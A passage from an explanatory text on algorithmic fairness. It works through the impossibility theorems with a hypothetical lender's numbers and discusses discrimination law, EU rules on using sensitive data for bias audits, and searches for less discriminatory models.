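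Northpointe could have equalized the false positive rates and kept predictive parity, but its tool would then have missed many more Black reoffenders, about 70 percent of them by Chouldechova's calculation. She thought it might be better in some cases to give up predictive parity, since both error rates could then be equal.

### What equal predictive values would cost the lender

For the lender's group A, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 4, and for group B it is 1.5. Suppose the lender wants its loans to group B to be as safe as its loans to group A, with 92.3 percent of borrowers repaying, and still wants to approve 90 percent of group B's good borrowers. Its false positive rate for group B must then be:

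$$\text{FPR}_B = 1.5 \times \frac{60}{720} \times 0.9 = 0.1125$$

The lender would approve 45 of group B's 400 would-be defaulters instead of 120, while still approving 60 of group A's 200. Equalized odds would fail because the false positive rate would be 11.25 percent for group B and 30 percent for group A. Group B's approval rate would fall from 66 to 58.5 percent, and the ratio of approval rates from 0.846 to 0.75, so the lender would no longer pass the four-fifths rule.

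The lender would also need a more accurate model for group B. The current model approves good borrowers at three times the rate of defaulters, and the new one would have to approve them at eight times the rate. Without a better model, the lender would have to set a stricter cutoff for group B, which would reject more good borrowers as well as more defaulters. If the stricter cutoff approved 40 percent of group B's good borrowers and 5 percent of its defaulters, the predictive value would reach the required level, but the lender would approve only 26 percent of the group.

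Relaxing the standard for group A doesn't fix the ratio. To lower group A's predictive value to 81.8 percent while still approving 90 percent of the group's good borrowers, the lender would have to approve 80 percent of the group's defaulters. That would raise group A's approval rate to 88 percent, and the ratio would again be 0.75.

The two ratios match because a group's approval rate equals *p* × TPR/PPV, where *p* is the group's base rate. When two groups have the same TPR and the same PPV, their approval rates have the same ratio as their base rates, which here is 60 to 80. So a lender that achieves equal opportunity and predictive parity will fail the four-fifths rule whenever one group's base rate is less than 80 percent of the other's.

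Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds too. An approval rate is the sum of *p* × TPR and (1 − *p*) × FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap in approvals is:

$$(p_A - p_B)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) = 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$$

The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves good borrowers and defaulters at the same rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives an example of the second case. In one age group 33 percent of mortgage applicants repay on time, and in the other 10 percent do. The model approves 30 percent of good borrowers and 30 percent of defaulters in both groups, so it meets both criteria but does no better than a lottery. Bargh and his colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research center, advise checking base rates before relying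 on demographic parity. Auditors often use that metric because they can compute it without knowing anyone's true outcome, so they can apply it without ever seeing the base rates.

### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's relation applies after someone has set a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, using three conditions:

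- **Calibration within groups**, in a slightly strict form: of the people who score 0.8, 80 percent in each group must have the outcome.
- **Balance for the positive class**: people who have the outcome must receive the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class**: people who do not have the outcome must also receive the same average score in both groups.

A score can satisfy all three only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly.

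The lender's two groups are enough to show why. Let *x* be the average score of applicants who would default and *y* the average score of those who would repay. The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in each group must add up to the number of people who would repay:

$$200x + 800y = 800 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 400x + 600y = 600$$

The first equation simplifies to *x* = 4(1 − *y*) and the second to *x* = 1.5(1 − *y*). Both can hold only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, so every good borrower must score 1 and every defaulter 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. One of these solutions gives every applicant the same score, which meets all three conditions but doesn't help the lender distinguish good borrowers from defaulters.

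Kleinberg and his colleagues point out that the proof applies equally to human judgment, because it doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at the scores. A lender therefore can't avoid the conflict by replacing its model with loan officers.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) report in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers studying educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts by the 1970s. They also prove that pairs of conditions conflict when base rates differ between groups. A score can't have the same distribution in both groups and also mean the same thing in both. If it has the same distribution in both groups overall, and again among people with the same outcome, it carries no information about the outcome.

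### How large the violations must be

Kleinberg and his colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the data nearly fit one of the two exceptions. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) found an exact relation between the size of the violations and the accuracy of the score.

Their result requires global calibration. With both groups pooled, people who score 0.8 must have the outcome 80 percent of the time. A score can meet this condition and still be miscalibrated within each group, if it is too high for one and too low for the other. For a yes-or-no outcome, global calibration implies:

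$$\text{miscalibration} + \text{imbalance} = \text{MSE} \times \big[P(G=a \mid Y=1) - P(G=a \mid Y=0)\big]$$

Miscalibration is the sum of the gaps between the two groups' actual repayment rates at each score. Imbalance is the sum of the gaps between the two groups' average scores for people with the same outcome. Both sums give more weight to scores and outcomes that are common and include many people from each group. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with repayment counted as 1 and default as 0.

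The term in brackets depends only on the applicants. Group A has 800 of the lender's 1,400 good borrowers, or 57.1 percent, and 200 of its 600 defaulters, or 33.3 percent, so the term is 0.238. If a score has a mean squared error of 0.15, the violations therefore add up to about 0.036. If the lender gave every applicant a score of 0.7, the overall repayment rate, the error would be 0.21 and the violations would add up to 0.05.

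The lender's actual decisions also fit the identity. Overall, 87.5 percent of approved applicants repay, and 25 percent of refused applicants would have. If the lender treats these two figures as scores, the mean squared error is 0.131 and the total is 0.031. Because the error rates are equal, the imbalance is zero, and the whole total comes from differences between the groups in repayment rates among applicants given the same decision. Three-fifths of it comes from the gap in predictive values, and the rest comes from the refused applicants, of whom 36.4 percent in group A and 17.6 percent in group B would have repaid.

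The identity implies that a less accurate score increases the total violation of the fairness criteria, and that a change that keeps accuracy constant only redistributes the violations among them. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy that developers often describe can still hold for a single metric, but not for the total. Elzayn and Goldin saw this in the COMPAS data when they penalized a model for giving the groups unequal average scores among people who reoffended. As they increased the penalty, that imbalance shrank, but miscalibration and the total violation grew.

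The total does not measure harm, because violations in opposite directions cancel out. A model with a small total could still have one large violation favoring one group and another favoring the other. The link to accuracy also depends on the outcome being yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example with a graded outcome in which an imperfect score meets all the conditions even though the groups have different averages.

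### Why a longer checklist doesn't certify fairness

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of tests can certify that a model is fair by their definition, so a regulator could not guarantee this kind of fairness by requiring more tests.

They treat each criterion as a comparison of averages. For demographic parity, each person counts as 1 if the model approves them and 0 if not, and the auditor compares the two groups' averages. Other criteria average other numbers. The full difference between the groups' data can then be represented as an arrow, δ, in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, *v*, and the groups pass if the answer is zero:

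$$\langle v_1, \delta \rangle = \langle v_2, \delta \rangle = \dots = \langle v_m, \delta \rangle = 0$$

A list of *m* criteria covers at most *m* of the directions in which two groups' data can differ. If the groups pass every test but their data still differ, the difference lies in a direction the list doesn't cover. The auditor can add a criterion that detects it, but another pair of groups could pass the longer list and still differ. For example, two groups can have the same average income and the same spread of incomes but different shares of very poor people.

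The proof is sound, but its definition of fairness requires the two groups to have identical data. That is much more than most people mean by fairness, and more than any of the laws covered so far require. If more people in group A owned bicycles, for example, the definition would be violated even if the lender ignored bicycle ownership in every loan decision.

The problem is much smaller for a yes-or-no decision with a yes-or-no outcome. Three numbers for each group (the base rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate) determine every other rate in the lender's table, so three comparisons cover the whole table. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that a finite list can certify a limited class of criteria like this one. In their experiments on the COMPAS data, the difference that remained after only the two best criteria was too small to measure. The theorem is a good answer to a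 developer who claims that its model is fair in every respect because it passed every test, but it has less force against a law that requires one particular comparison.

The same paper contains a bound that a lender could use. For yes-or-no decisions, the gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR for either group. The lender has an approval gap of 0.12 and no error-rate gaps, so its total is already at the minimum of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. To halve the approval gap to 6 points without predicting any worse, it would have to accept a gap of at least 6 points in one of its error rates.

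### Do the theorems make fairness law incoherent?

A company accused of discrimination might cite these results in its defense, arguing that no model can meet every fairness criterion, so a law that requires fairness requires the impossible, and the company's choice of metric was as lawful as any other. This argument has four premises: that the law requires exact equality, that it requires two criteria that conflict, that the groups' base rates truly differ, and that the recorded outcomes are valid.

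#### Exact equality

The first premise is false for the laws described so far. The four-fifths rule allows a sizable gap, and in *Seymour-Smith* the Court of Justice did not consider a ratio of 0.89 enough on its own to indicate discrimination.

Allowing small gaps between groups greatly increases the number of ways to meet the criteria together. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of rates that satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds, varying each rate in steps of one percentage point. They found 3,640 combinations when they allowed no gaps, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 when they allowed gaps of up to 10 points. With gaps of up to 5 points, there were still many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

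Small gaps on some fairness criteria don't guarantee a small gap on another. The lender's base rates differ by exactly 20 points, and its predictive values are too far apart to meet a 5-point tolerance. A better model could meet it by still approving 90 percent of good borrowers in each group, but only 18 percent of group A's defaulters and 14 percent of group B's. The predictive values would then be 95.2 and 90.6 percent, so the gaps in all three measures would be under 5 points. But the approval ratio would be 0.79, and the lender would narrowly fail the four-fifths rule.

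For each task in five real datasets, Bell and colleagues also checked whether any set of people would meet the criteria if 30 percent of the selections were mistakes. In Taiwanese loan data, where default rates for men and women differed by about 3 points, they found such a set however many people they selected. They found none for a German-language exam in Ukraine, because the base rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban ones. They also found none for men and women in the Ukrainian-language exam, where the gap was only 6.4 points but both base rates were low. The search used everyone's actual outcome, so finding a set shows that one exists, but a real model might not be able to find it from the information available in advance.

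#### Two conflicting criteria

The second premise is not much stronger. None of the statutes covered so far names equalized odds or predictive parity. Showing a gap in approval rates is only the first step in an American disparate-impact case. If the lender equalized its predictive values and its approval ratio fell to 0.75, that ratio alone would not mean it had broken the law. The lender could use Chouldechova's relation to explain the ratio, but it would still have to address any less discriminatory alternative.

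Developers can also apply the criteria to different outputs. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) requires the score to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates across groups. The impossibility theorems rule out meeting both criteria with a single output, but the score and the decision are separate outputs. A calibrated score with one cutoff for everyone can produce a given set of lending decisions if, in each group, the approved applicants repay at a rate at or above the cutoff and the refused applicants would have repaid at a rate below it.

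Calibrated scores with a single cutoff can produce the lender's decisions if the cutoff is above 0.364 and no higher than 0.818. For example, the lender could give approved applicants a score of 0.923 in group A and 0.818 in group B, give refused applicants 0.364 in group A and 0.176 in group B, and approve everyone who scores at least 0.5. The scores would be calibrated and the error rates equal, but predictive parity would still fail, and each score would depend explicitly on the applicant's group. A lender that loses more than four and a half times as much on a default as it forgoes by refusing a good borrower would want a cutoff above 0.818, so this arrangement wouldn't suit it.

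Reich and Vijaykumar tried the method on survey data about whether Americans could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities. The most accurate model approved 79.5 percent of reliable payers with more education and 66.1 percent of those with less. Their method approved 72.7 percent of both, and the lender's loss rose from 0.517 to 0.532. When they removed the sensitive inputs instead, the loss rose to 0.591 and the approval rates fell to 60.3 and 51.8 percent.

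Some philosophers argue that not all the criteria are requirements of fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads. An algorithm predicts heads if that chance is above one half. It seems perfectly fair, because it uses all the relevant information and not which room the person is in. If one room has equal numbers of coins marked 0.9 and 0.1, and the other has equal numbers marked 0.6 and 0.4, half the coins in each room land heads, but the false positive rate is 10 percent in the first room and 40 percent in the second. Hedden concludes that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness, while calibration within groups may be.

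The legal scholar Deborah Hellman leans toward error rates instead. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that predictive parity concerns what a decision-maker should believe about people, while error rates bear on how it should treat them. She therefore sees a difference between groups in the balance of false positives and false negatives as a sign of possible unfairness, though not proof. If either Hedden or Hellman is right, the theorems do not show that fairness conflicts with itself. But the two favor different criteria, so legislators can't avoid the choice by deferring to scholars. Hedden's coin example also leaves out much of what makes real cases hard, including the ways employers and lenders can influence the odds they are trying to predict.

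#### True differences in base rates

The third premise does not always hold, because base rates can change. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who change their behavior in response to the rewards and penalties attached to a decision. In their model, the institution first equalizes the error rates across groups, partly by randomizing some decisions. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties until both groups behave in the same way. This makes the base rates equal, so equalized odds and predictive parity can hold together.

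The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. For example, a lender might have to offer group B a larger refund for repaying in full. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, which many people accept. But if the groups were racial, a lender that set its terms this way would be committing disparate treatment. Penn and Patty also identify many situations in which an institution can meet both criteria with equal consequences for everyone. Their results are theoretical and don't show whether real borrowers would respond strongly enough.

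#### Valid outcomes

The fourth premise is weakest in criminal justice, where recorded offenses are used to measure actual ones. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If 60 percent of both groups in Broward County had reoffended, and police had caught 85 percent of the Black reoffenders and 65 percent of the white ones, the recorded rates would have been 51 and 39 percent. Those are the rates in the data, even though the true rates in this example are equal. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened, and the court records aren't enough to find out.

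Loan repayment is easier to record, at least for approved applicants. Bad records don't remove the conflict between the fairness criteria, because the arithmetic applies to whatever numbers an auditor uses. But when records are bad, a company can't assume that a recorded difference in base rates is real.

#### Balancing the criteria

A statute that required two conflicting fairness criteria to hold exactly would be incoherent, and legislators should avoid writing one. Most existing laws instead fail to say how much weight each criterion deserves. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, point out that lawyers routinely deal with conflicts like this. When two rights collide, a court usually tries to satisfy each in part rather than declare the law meaningless.

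Zehlike and colleagues built a method that calculates what each group's scores would look like under calibration, under balance for the positive class and under balance for the negative class, then blends the three according to weights the user chooses. They tested it on COMPAS data and on product rankings from Zalando, an online retailer. A lender could use such weights to explain to a court what it had given up and why. The court would still have to decide, without guidance from the method, whether the weights were acceptable. Because the method adjusts each group's scores separately, the lender also has to know which group every applicant belongs to.

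## Measuring and correcting disparities without using protected traits

A lender can't calculate any of the group metrics without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Many methods of narrowing a gap need the same information. But discrimination law restricts decisions based on protected traits, and privacy law restricts the collection of data on some of them. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "legal conundrum" in the EU, where the AI Act requires bias audits of high-risk systems but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mostly prohibits processing the sensitive data those audits need.

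The severity of the conflict depends on when a developer uses the protected trait. Testing a finished model for disparities is the least controversial use, and setting a different cutoff for each group is the most controversial. Most of the current dispute is about the two uses in between, which are training a model to produce smaller disparities and choosing among several models by comparing their disparities.

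### Testing with sensitive data

American law generally lets companies compare their results by group, but they often lack the data to do it. Mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, but federal credit rules generally bar lenders from asking about these traits for a car loan or credit card, with exceptions such as when a lender is testing its own compliance.

In the EU, the GDPR prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless an exception applies. A company therefore needs an exception to test for gaps by ethnicity. It can test for gaps by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules, because neither is on the list.

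The AI Act originally provided one in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a new Article 4a. A law firm's marked-up text, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the six conditions a company has to meet:

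1. It can't detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data.
2. It limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorized people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
4. It doesn't transfer the data to other parties or let them have access.
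5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Some of these safeguards make auditing harder. The ban on sharing makes it difficult to use the kind of outside auditor New York City requires. A company that retrains its model a year later may have to collect the data again because of the duty to delete it.

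Article 4a also covers deployers of high-risk systems, such as a bank that buys a scoring model from a vendor, and both providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The regulation's preamble gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licenses, where bias could shut some groups out of a public service. For these newly covered providers and deployers, the processing must be strictly necessary to deal with biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

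The extension permits testing but explicitly does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias, but the bank in the example can decide not to. If the bank finds a disparity, a rejected applicant might use the result as evidence in court, so permission alone may not lead to much testing.

In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities supported the extension in the European Commission's draft in principle, since undetected bias can harm more people than the testing does. But they objected that the draft weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary," and they wanted testing outside high-risk systems limited to cases where the bias would have sufficiently serious effects. They also asked for examples and warned that the wording left it unclear whether the newly covered companies had a duty to test.

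The final text met most of these objections. Legislators restored the strict necessity requirement, listed the kinds of harm that count, added the permit example and stated that there was no duty. They didn't add a separate test for how serious the bias must be.

### Guessing who belongs to which group

An auditor without group data can try to infer it. American regulators have used a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live. For a person with surname *s* in neighborhood *z*, the probability of belonging to group B is:

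$$P(G=b \mid s,z) = \frac{P(G=b \mid s)\,P(z \mid G=b)}{P(G=a \mid s)\,P(z \mid G=a) + P(G=b \mid s)\,P(z \mid G=b)}$$

Suppose that 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, and that the applicant's neighborhood is home to 3 of every 10,000 members of group B but only 1 of every 10,000 members of group A. Adding the neighborhood information raises the probability that the applicant belongs to group B from 40 to 67 percent. The formula assumes that, within a group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live in the neighborhood.

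The effect of wrong guesses depends on who gets misclassified. If an auditor misclassifies a random 15 percent of each of the example lender's two groups, the approval rates appear to be 76.2 and 67.8 percent instead of 78 and 66, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to 8.4.

But errors in guessing people's group from their addresses are rarely random. Suppose the 150 members of group B whom the auditor mistakes for group A live in richer neighborhoods, and the lender approves 90 percent of them. The 150 members of group A mistaken for group B live in poorer neighborhoods, and the lender approves 50 percent of them. The apparent approval rates are then 84 and 60 percent. The auditor would report a gap of 24 points, twice the real one, and the lender would seem to fail the four-fifths rule.

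In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) inferred mortgage applicants' race from their location and compared the results with records that included their race. Assigning each applicant to a group once the probability of membership passed a cutoff usually exaggerated the gap between groups, by an amount that varied greatly with the cutoff. Counting each applicant partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities, tended to understate the gap. An auditor who relies on inferred groups should therefore report a range of estimates and, where possible, check the method on a sample of people who have stated their group.

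Guessing people's protected traits instead of asking for them doesn't avoid European privacy law. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly. The AI Act also bans systems that use individuals' biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their race, with an exception for labeling lawfully acquired datasets.

### Using the trait to decide

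Once a company has found a gap between two groups, the most direct correction is to treat their members differently. In the United States this risks liability for disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. In 1991 Congress explicitly prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Before then, the federal employment service had been reporting some applicants' scores as percentiles within their own racial group.

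The leading case on less direct corrections is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant, and 58 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 32 percent of Black candidates. The gap on the captain's exam was similar. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had passed sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4.

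The Court held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven's pass rates failed the four-fifths rule, but the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less discriminatory results. The Court added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

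Scholars disagree about what *Ricci* means for correcting a model. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, read the case as a warning against correcting an algorithm after its results are known, and recommended building fairness in from the start. Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the city's mistake was to take results away from identifiable people who had already taken the exam. On her reading, an employer may audit a model and revise it for future applicants. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, thought courts were likely to treat many fairness techniques as affirmative action, and that the Supreme Court's cases on university admissions were incompatible with giving race a numerical weight.

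Kim's distinction fits the facts of *Ricci* better, since nobody has earned a result under a model the company hasn't used yet. But later rulings have made the outcome less certain. In *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing case, the Court approved race-neutral efforts to remedy disparate impact but warned that racial targets could raise constitutional problems. In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In *Ames* (2025), it held that members of a majority group don't need extra evidence to bring an employment discrimination claim, so a white or male applicant who objects to a correction faces the same burden as anyone else.

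European law sets similar limits through different rules. Direct discrimination doesn't require intent, so a company's good motives don't excuse separate cutoffs for different groups. Using a criterion inseparable from a protected trait can also be direct discrimination. The Court of Justice held in 1990 that this was true of refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant. In 2011 it struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics supported the difference.

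EU law allows some positive action, the European term for measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because officials assessed each candidate individually and could still choose the man. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a preference for less qualified candidates. An automatic adjustment for every member of a group resembles the rule in *Kalanke*, and Article 4a does not change the equality directives. A company may therefore be allowed to process data on ethnicity to detect a bias but not to use it in deciding an individual application.

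### Training with the trait, then withholding it

Developers have tried to avoid this problem by using the trait only in training. The computer searches for an accurate rule with a small gap between the groups, but the finished model doesn't receive anyone's group as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) showed in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* how this method can harm people in the group it is supposed to help.

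The researchers created artificial records of 2,000 job candidates, in which women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11. Past hiring had depended only on experience. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had no bearing on past hiring. A model trained to equalize hiring rates between men and women nearly did so by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience who would have been hired without the correction, and it benefited some long-haired men with less experience.

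The same thing happened with real applications to a computer science master's program. In the roughly 9,000 records, men and women were admitted at almost equal rates, so the researchers added bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other inputs were only weakly related to gender. A model using them to tell which of two applicants, one woman and one man, was the woman would be right 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The correction changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including 5 women whose other characteristics resembled those of male applicants.

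*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how a corrected model might favor applicants interested in human-computer interaction, a subfield that more women have chosen, over those interested in machine learning. A woman who had gone into machine learning would then be among those disadvantaged by a correction meant to help women.

Lipton and colleagues also proved that separate cutoffs are at least as accurate as any such method that produces the same approval rates. The example lender could approve 72 percent of each group by refusing 60 more applicants from group A and approving 60 more from group B. If it knew everyone's group, it would choose the approved applicants in group A who were least likely to repay and the refused applicants in group B who were most likely to repay. Within each group, the approved applicants would still be those most likely to repay.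 If the model has to guess the groups from hair length or its equivalent, it picks some of the wrong people.

In the admissions data, the predicted admission rate for women was 71.4 percent of the rate for men before any correction. Training with the trait raised this ratio to 77.6 percent at most. Separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3 percent with the same accuracy, and to about 100 percent with less than a 1 percent loss of accuracy. On census income data, the training method lowered the ratio from 31 to 29 percent, while separate cutoffs raised it to 52.9 percent. These experiments tested one training method, but the proof covers all such methods as long as the estimated probabilities are accurate, which they may not be when there is little data on group B.

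Setting separate cutoffs for each group is the most accurate correction and the easiest to understand, but it is also the one that discrimination law most clearly restricts. Withholding the trait from the model may not provide much legal protection. If the other inputs fully reveal the group, a flexible enough model can infer it and in effect apply separate cutoffs. Lipton and colleagues think a court should be just as suspicious of such a model. They also point out that withholding the trait creates a bad incentive, since a developer can improve the correction by adding inputs that predict the group but have nothing to do with the outcome.

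Protected information can also reach a model unintentionally. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank that lawfully uses nationality and place of birth in its money-laundering checks. If the bank's credit model uses the resulting risk score, nationality can affect the credit decision even though the model never receives it directly.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

A developer can also build several ordinary models, test each for disparities, and use the one with the smallest gap. Neither training nor scoring applicants then uses the protected trait. This works only if equally accurate models produce different gaps, which they often do.

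The example lender makes 320 mistakes among 2,000 applicants. Suppose a second model puts less weight on long credit histories and more on rent payments. It refuses 20 more of group A's good borrowers and approves 20 more of group B's. The approval rates are now 76 percent for group A and 68 percent for group B, so the gap has fallen from 12 points to 8. The lender still makes 320 mistakes, issues 1,440 loans and has 180 defaults. But equalized odds no longer holds, because the model approves 87.5 percent of group A's good borrowers and 93.3 percent of group B's.

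Many models can have almost the same average error while making their mistakes on different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. The model the computer finds may depend on the sample of past cases or on a random number used to start training.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black et al., 2024) argues that a company is unlikely to have chosen the fairest of the equally accurate models available to it by luck, so a less discriminatory one almost certainly exists, and the company can usually find it with some effort. The paper proposes that companies have a duty to search for it. Under the traditional test, the person suing has to identify the alternative, usually without the company's data.

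Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tried a simple search on two public datasets. For each type of model, they trained up to 100 versions on random samples of the data, picked the one with the smallest gap between groups, and measured its gap on new data. On census records used to predict income, this narrowed the gap by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and about 1 for random forests, which combine many trees. The random forest also became slightly more useful to the decision-maker, while the logistic regression became less useful. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

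These results support trying a search, but the gains were modest. On the census data, the chosen random forest had the smallest gap on new data only 30 to 37 percent of the time, depending on the search. A company that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later looks better, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing it for that.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) present a more thorough method in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. It uses mathematical optimization to search among linear models, which add up weighted inputs as a scorecard does. Laufer and colleagues explain that the method works on a fixed dataset and limits both kinds of error. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending as its example and recommends comparing different families of models as well as versions within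 one family.

In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), many people who work on American lenders' fairness testing said that when a model failed their tests, they looked for one with similar performance and a smaller disparity. Their methods and chances of success varied considerably. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within a performance tolerance of 1 or 2 percent. One complained that regulators had offered no concrete guidance on metrics.

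The legal standard is no clearer. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), courts and regulators have variously asked for an alternative that is "equally effective," is "approximately equally effective" or serves the same purpose. In its 2013 housing rule, HUD declined to require equal effectiveness and asked only for evidence that the alternative was more than hypothetical. In lending, creditworthiness is the only business objective courts have accepted as a justification for unequal results, according to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025). Even with that single objective, a court will find many more alternatives if it accepts a 2 percent loss of performance than if it accepts none.

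### Proving that no better model exists

A company might defend its model by saying it couldn't have narrowed the gap without losing accuracy. Laufer and colleagues found the point at which this claim becomes mathematically true. They measured a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, with the second rate weighted to reflect how serious mistakes are. With equal weights, the example lender scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A lender that knew every outcome in advance could equalize approval rates by approving all 600 good borrowers in group B and only 600 of the 800 in group A, and it would score 0.857.

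Equal approval rates therefore require a lower score only from a lender that already scores above 0.857. This lender doesn't, so it can't claim that the gap in its approval rates is mathematically unavoidable. But the calculation uses outcomes that no lender knows in advance, so it doesn't show that anyone could build the better model from the information in an application.

Checking for a better model is much harder. Laufer and colleagues proved that, even with complete information about the population, deciding whether a less discriminatory set of decisions exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But with the same information, a company can quickly get as close as it likes to the smallest possible gap, so the difficulty matters little if the law ignores trivial improvements.

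Measurements on the data available in court can also mislead. Suppose a plaintiff proposes a rule that approves everyone in the lender's training data who repaid, and everyone who applied after the model went into use. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap between groups on the new data, but it's useless as a lending policy. A flexible model can have the same flaw less obviously if it memorizes past cases. Developers normally detect this by testing on fresh data, but by the time of a trial both sides may have seen all the data there are. Laufer and colleagues conclude that measurements alone can't show whether a model is a genuine alternative. A court has to judge whether it would reasonably work on future applicants, and a simpler model usually deserves more trust.

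If two models looked identical before launch and later data show that the rejected one has a smaller disparity, the company did nothing wrong in choosing the other, but it would still make sense to switch. Laufer and colleagues suggest using only the data from before launch to decide whether the company was at fault, and all the data to decide what it should do next.

Newer statistical work gives both plaintiffs and companies something they can realistically show. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) tests whether limited data contradict the assumption that no alternative exists. A plaintiff could use a strong result, but a weak one wouldn't prove the company right, especially with a small sample. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) addresses plaintiffs who have little money and limited information about the model.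 *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives companies a rule for when to stop searching. A company keeps training models until the expected improvement from another one is too small to justify the effort. It can then show that it searched enough, which is more reasonable to ask for than proof that nothing better exists.

### The challenge to Colorado's law

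Whether governments may require companies to look for and reduce disparities is now a constitutional question. On April 9, 2026, xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general over the state's first AI law, which required reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk systems. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI brought claims based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. It objected in particular to the law's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

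The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the department's first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI regulation. The department argues that the law violates equal protection both by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination in favor of diversity. It says in its complaint that companies facing liability would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance."

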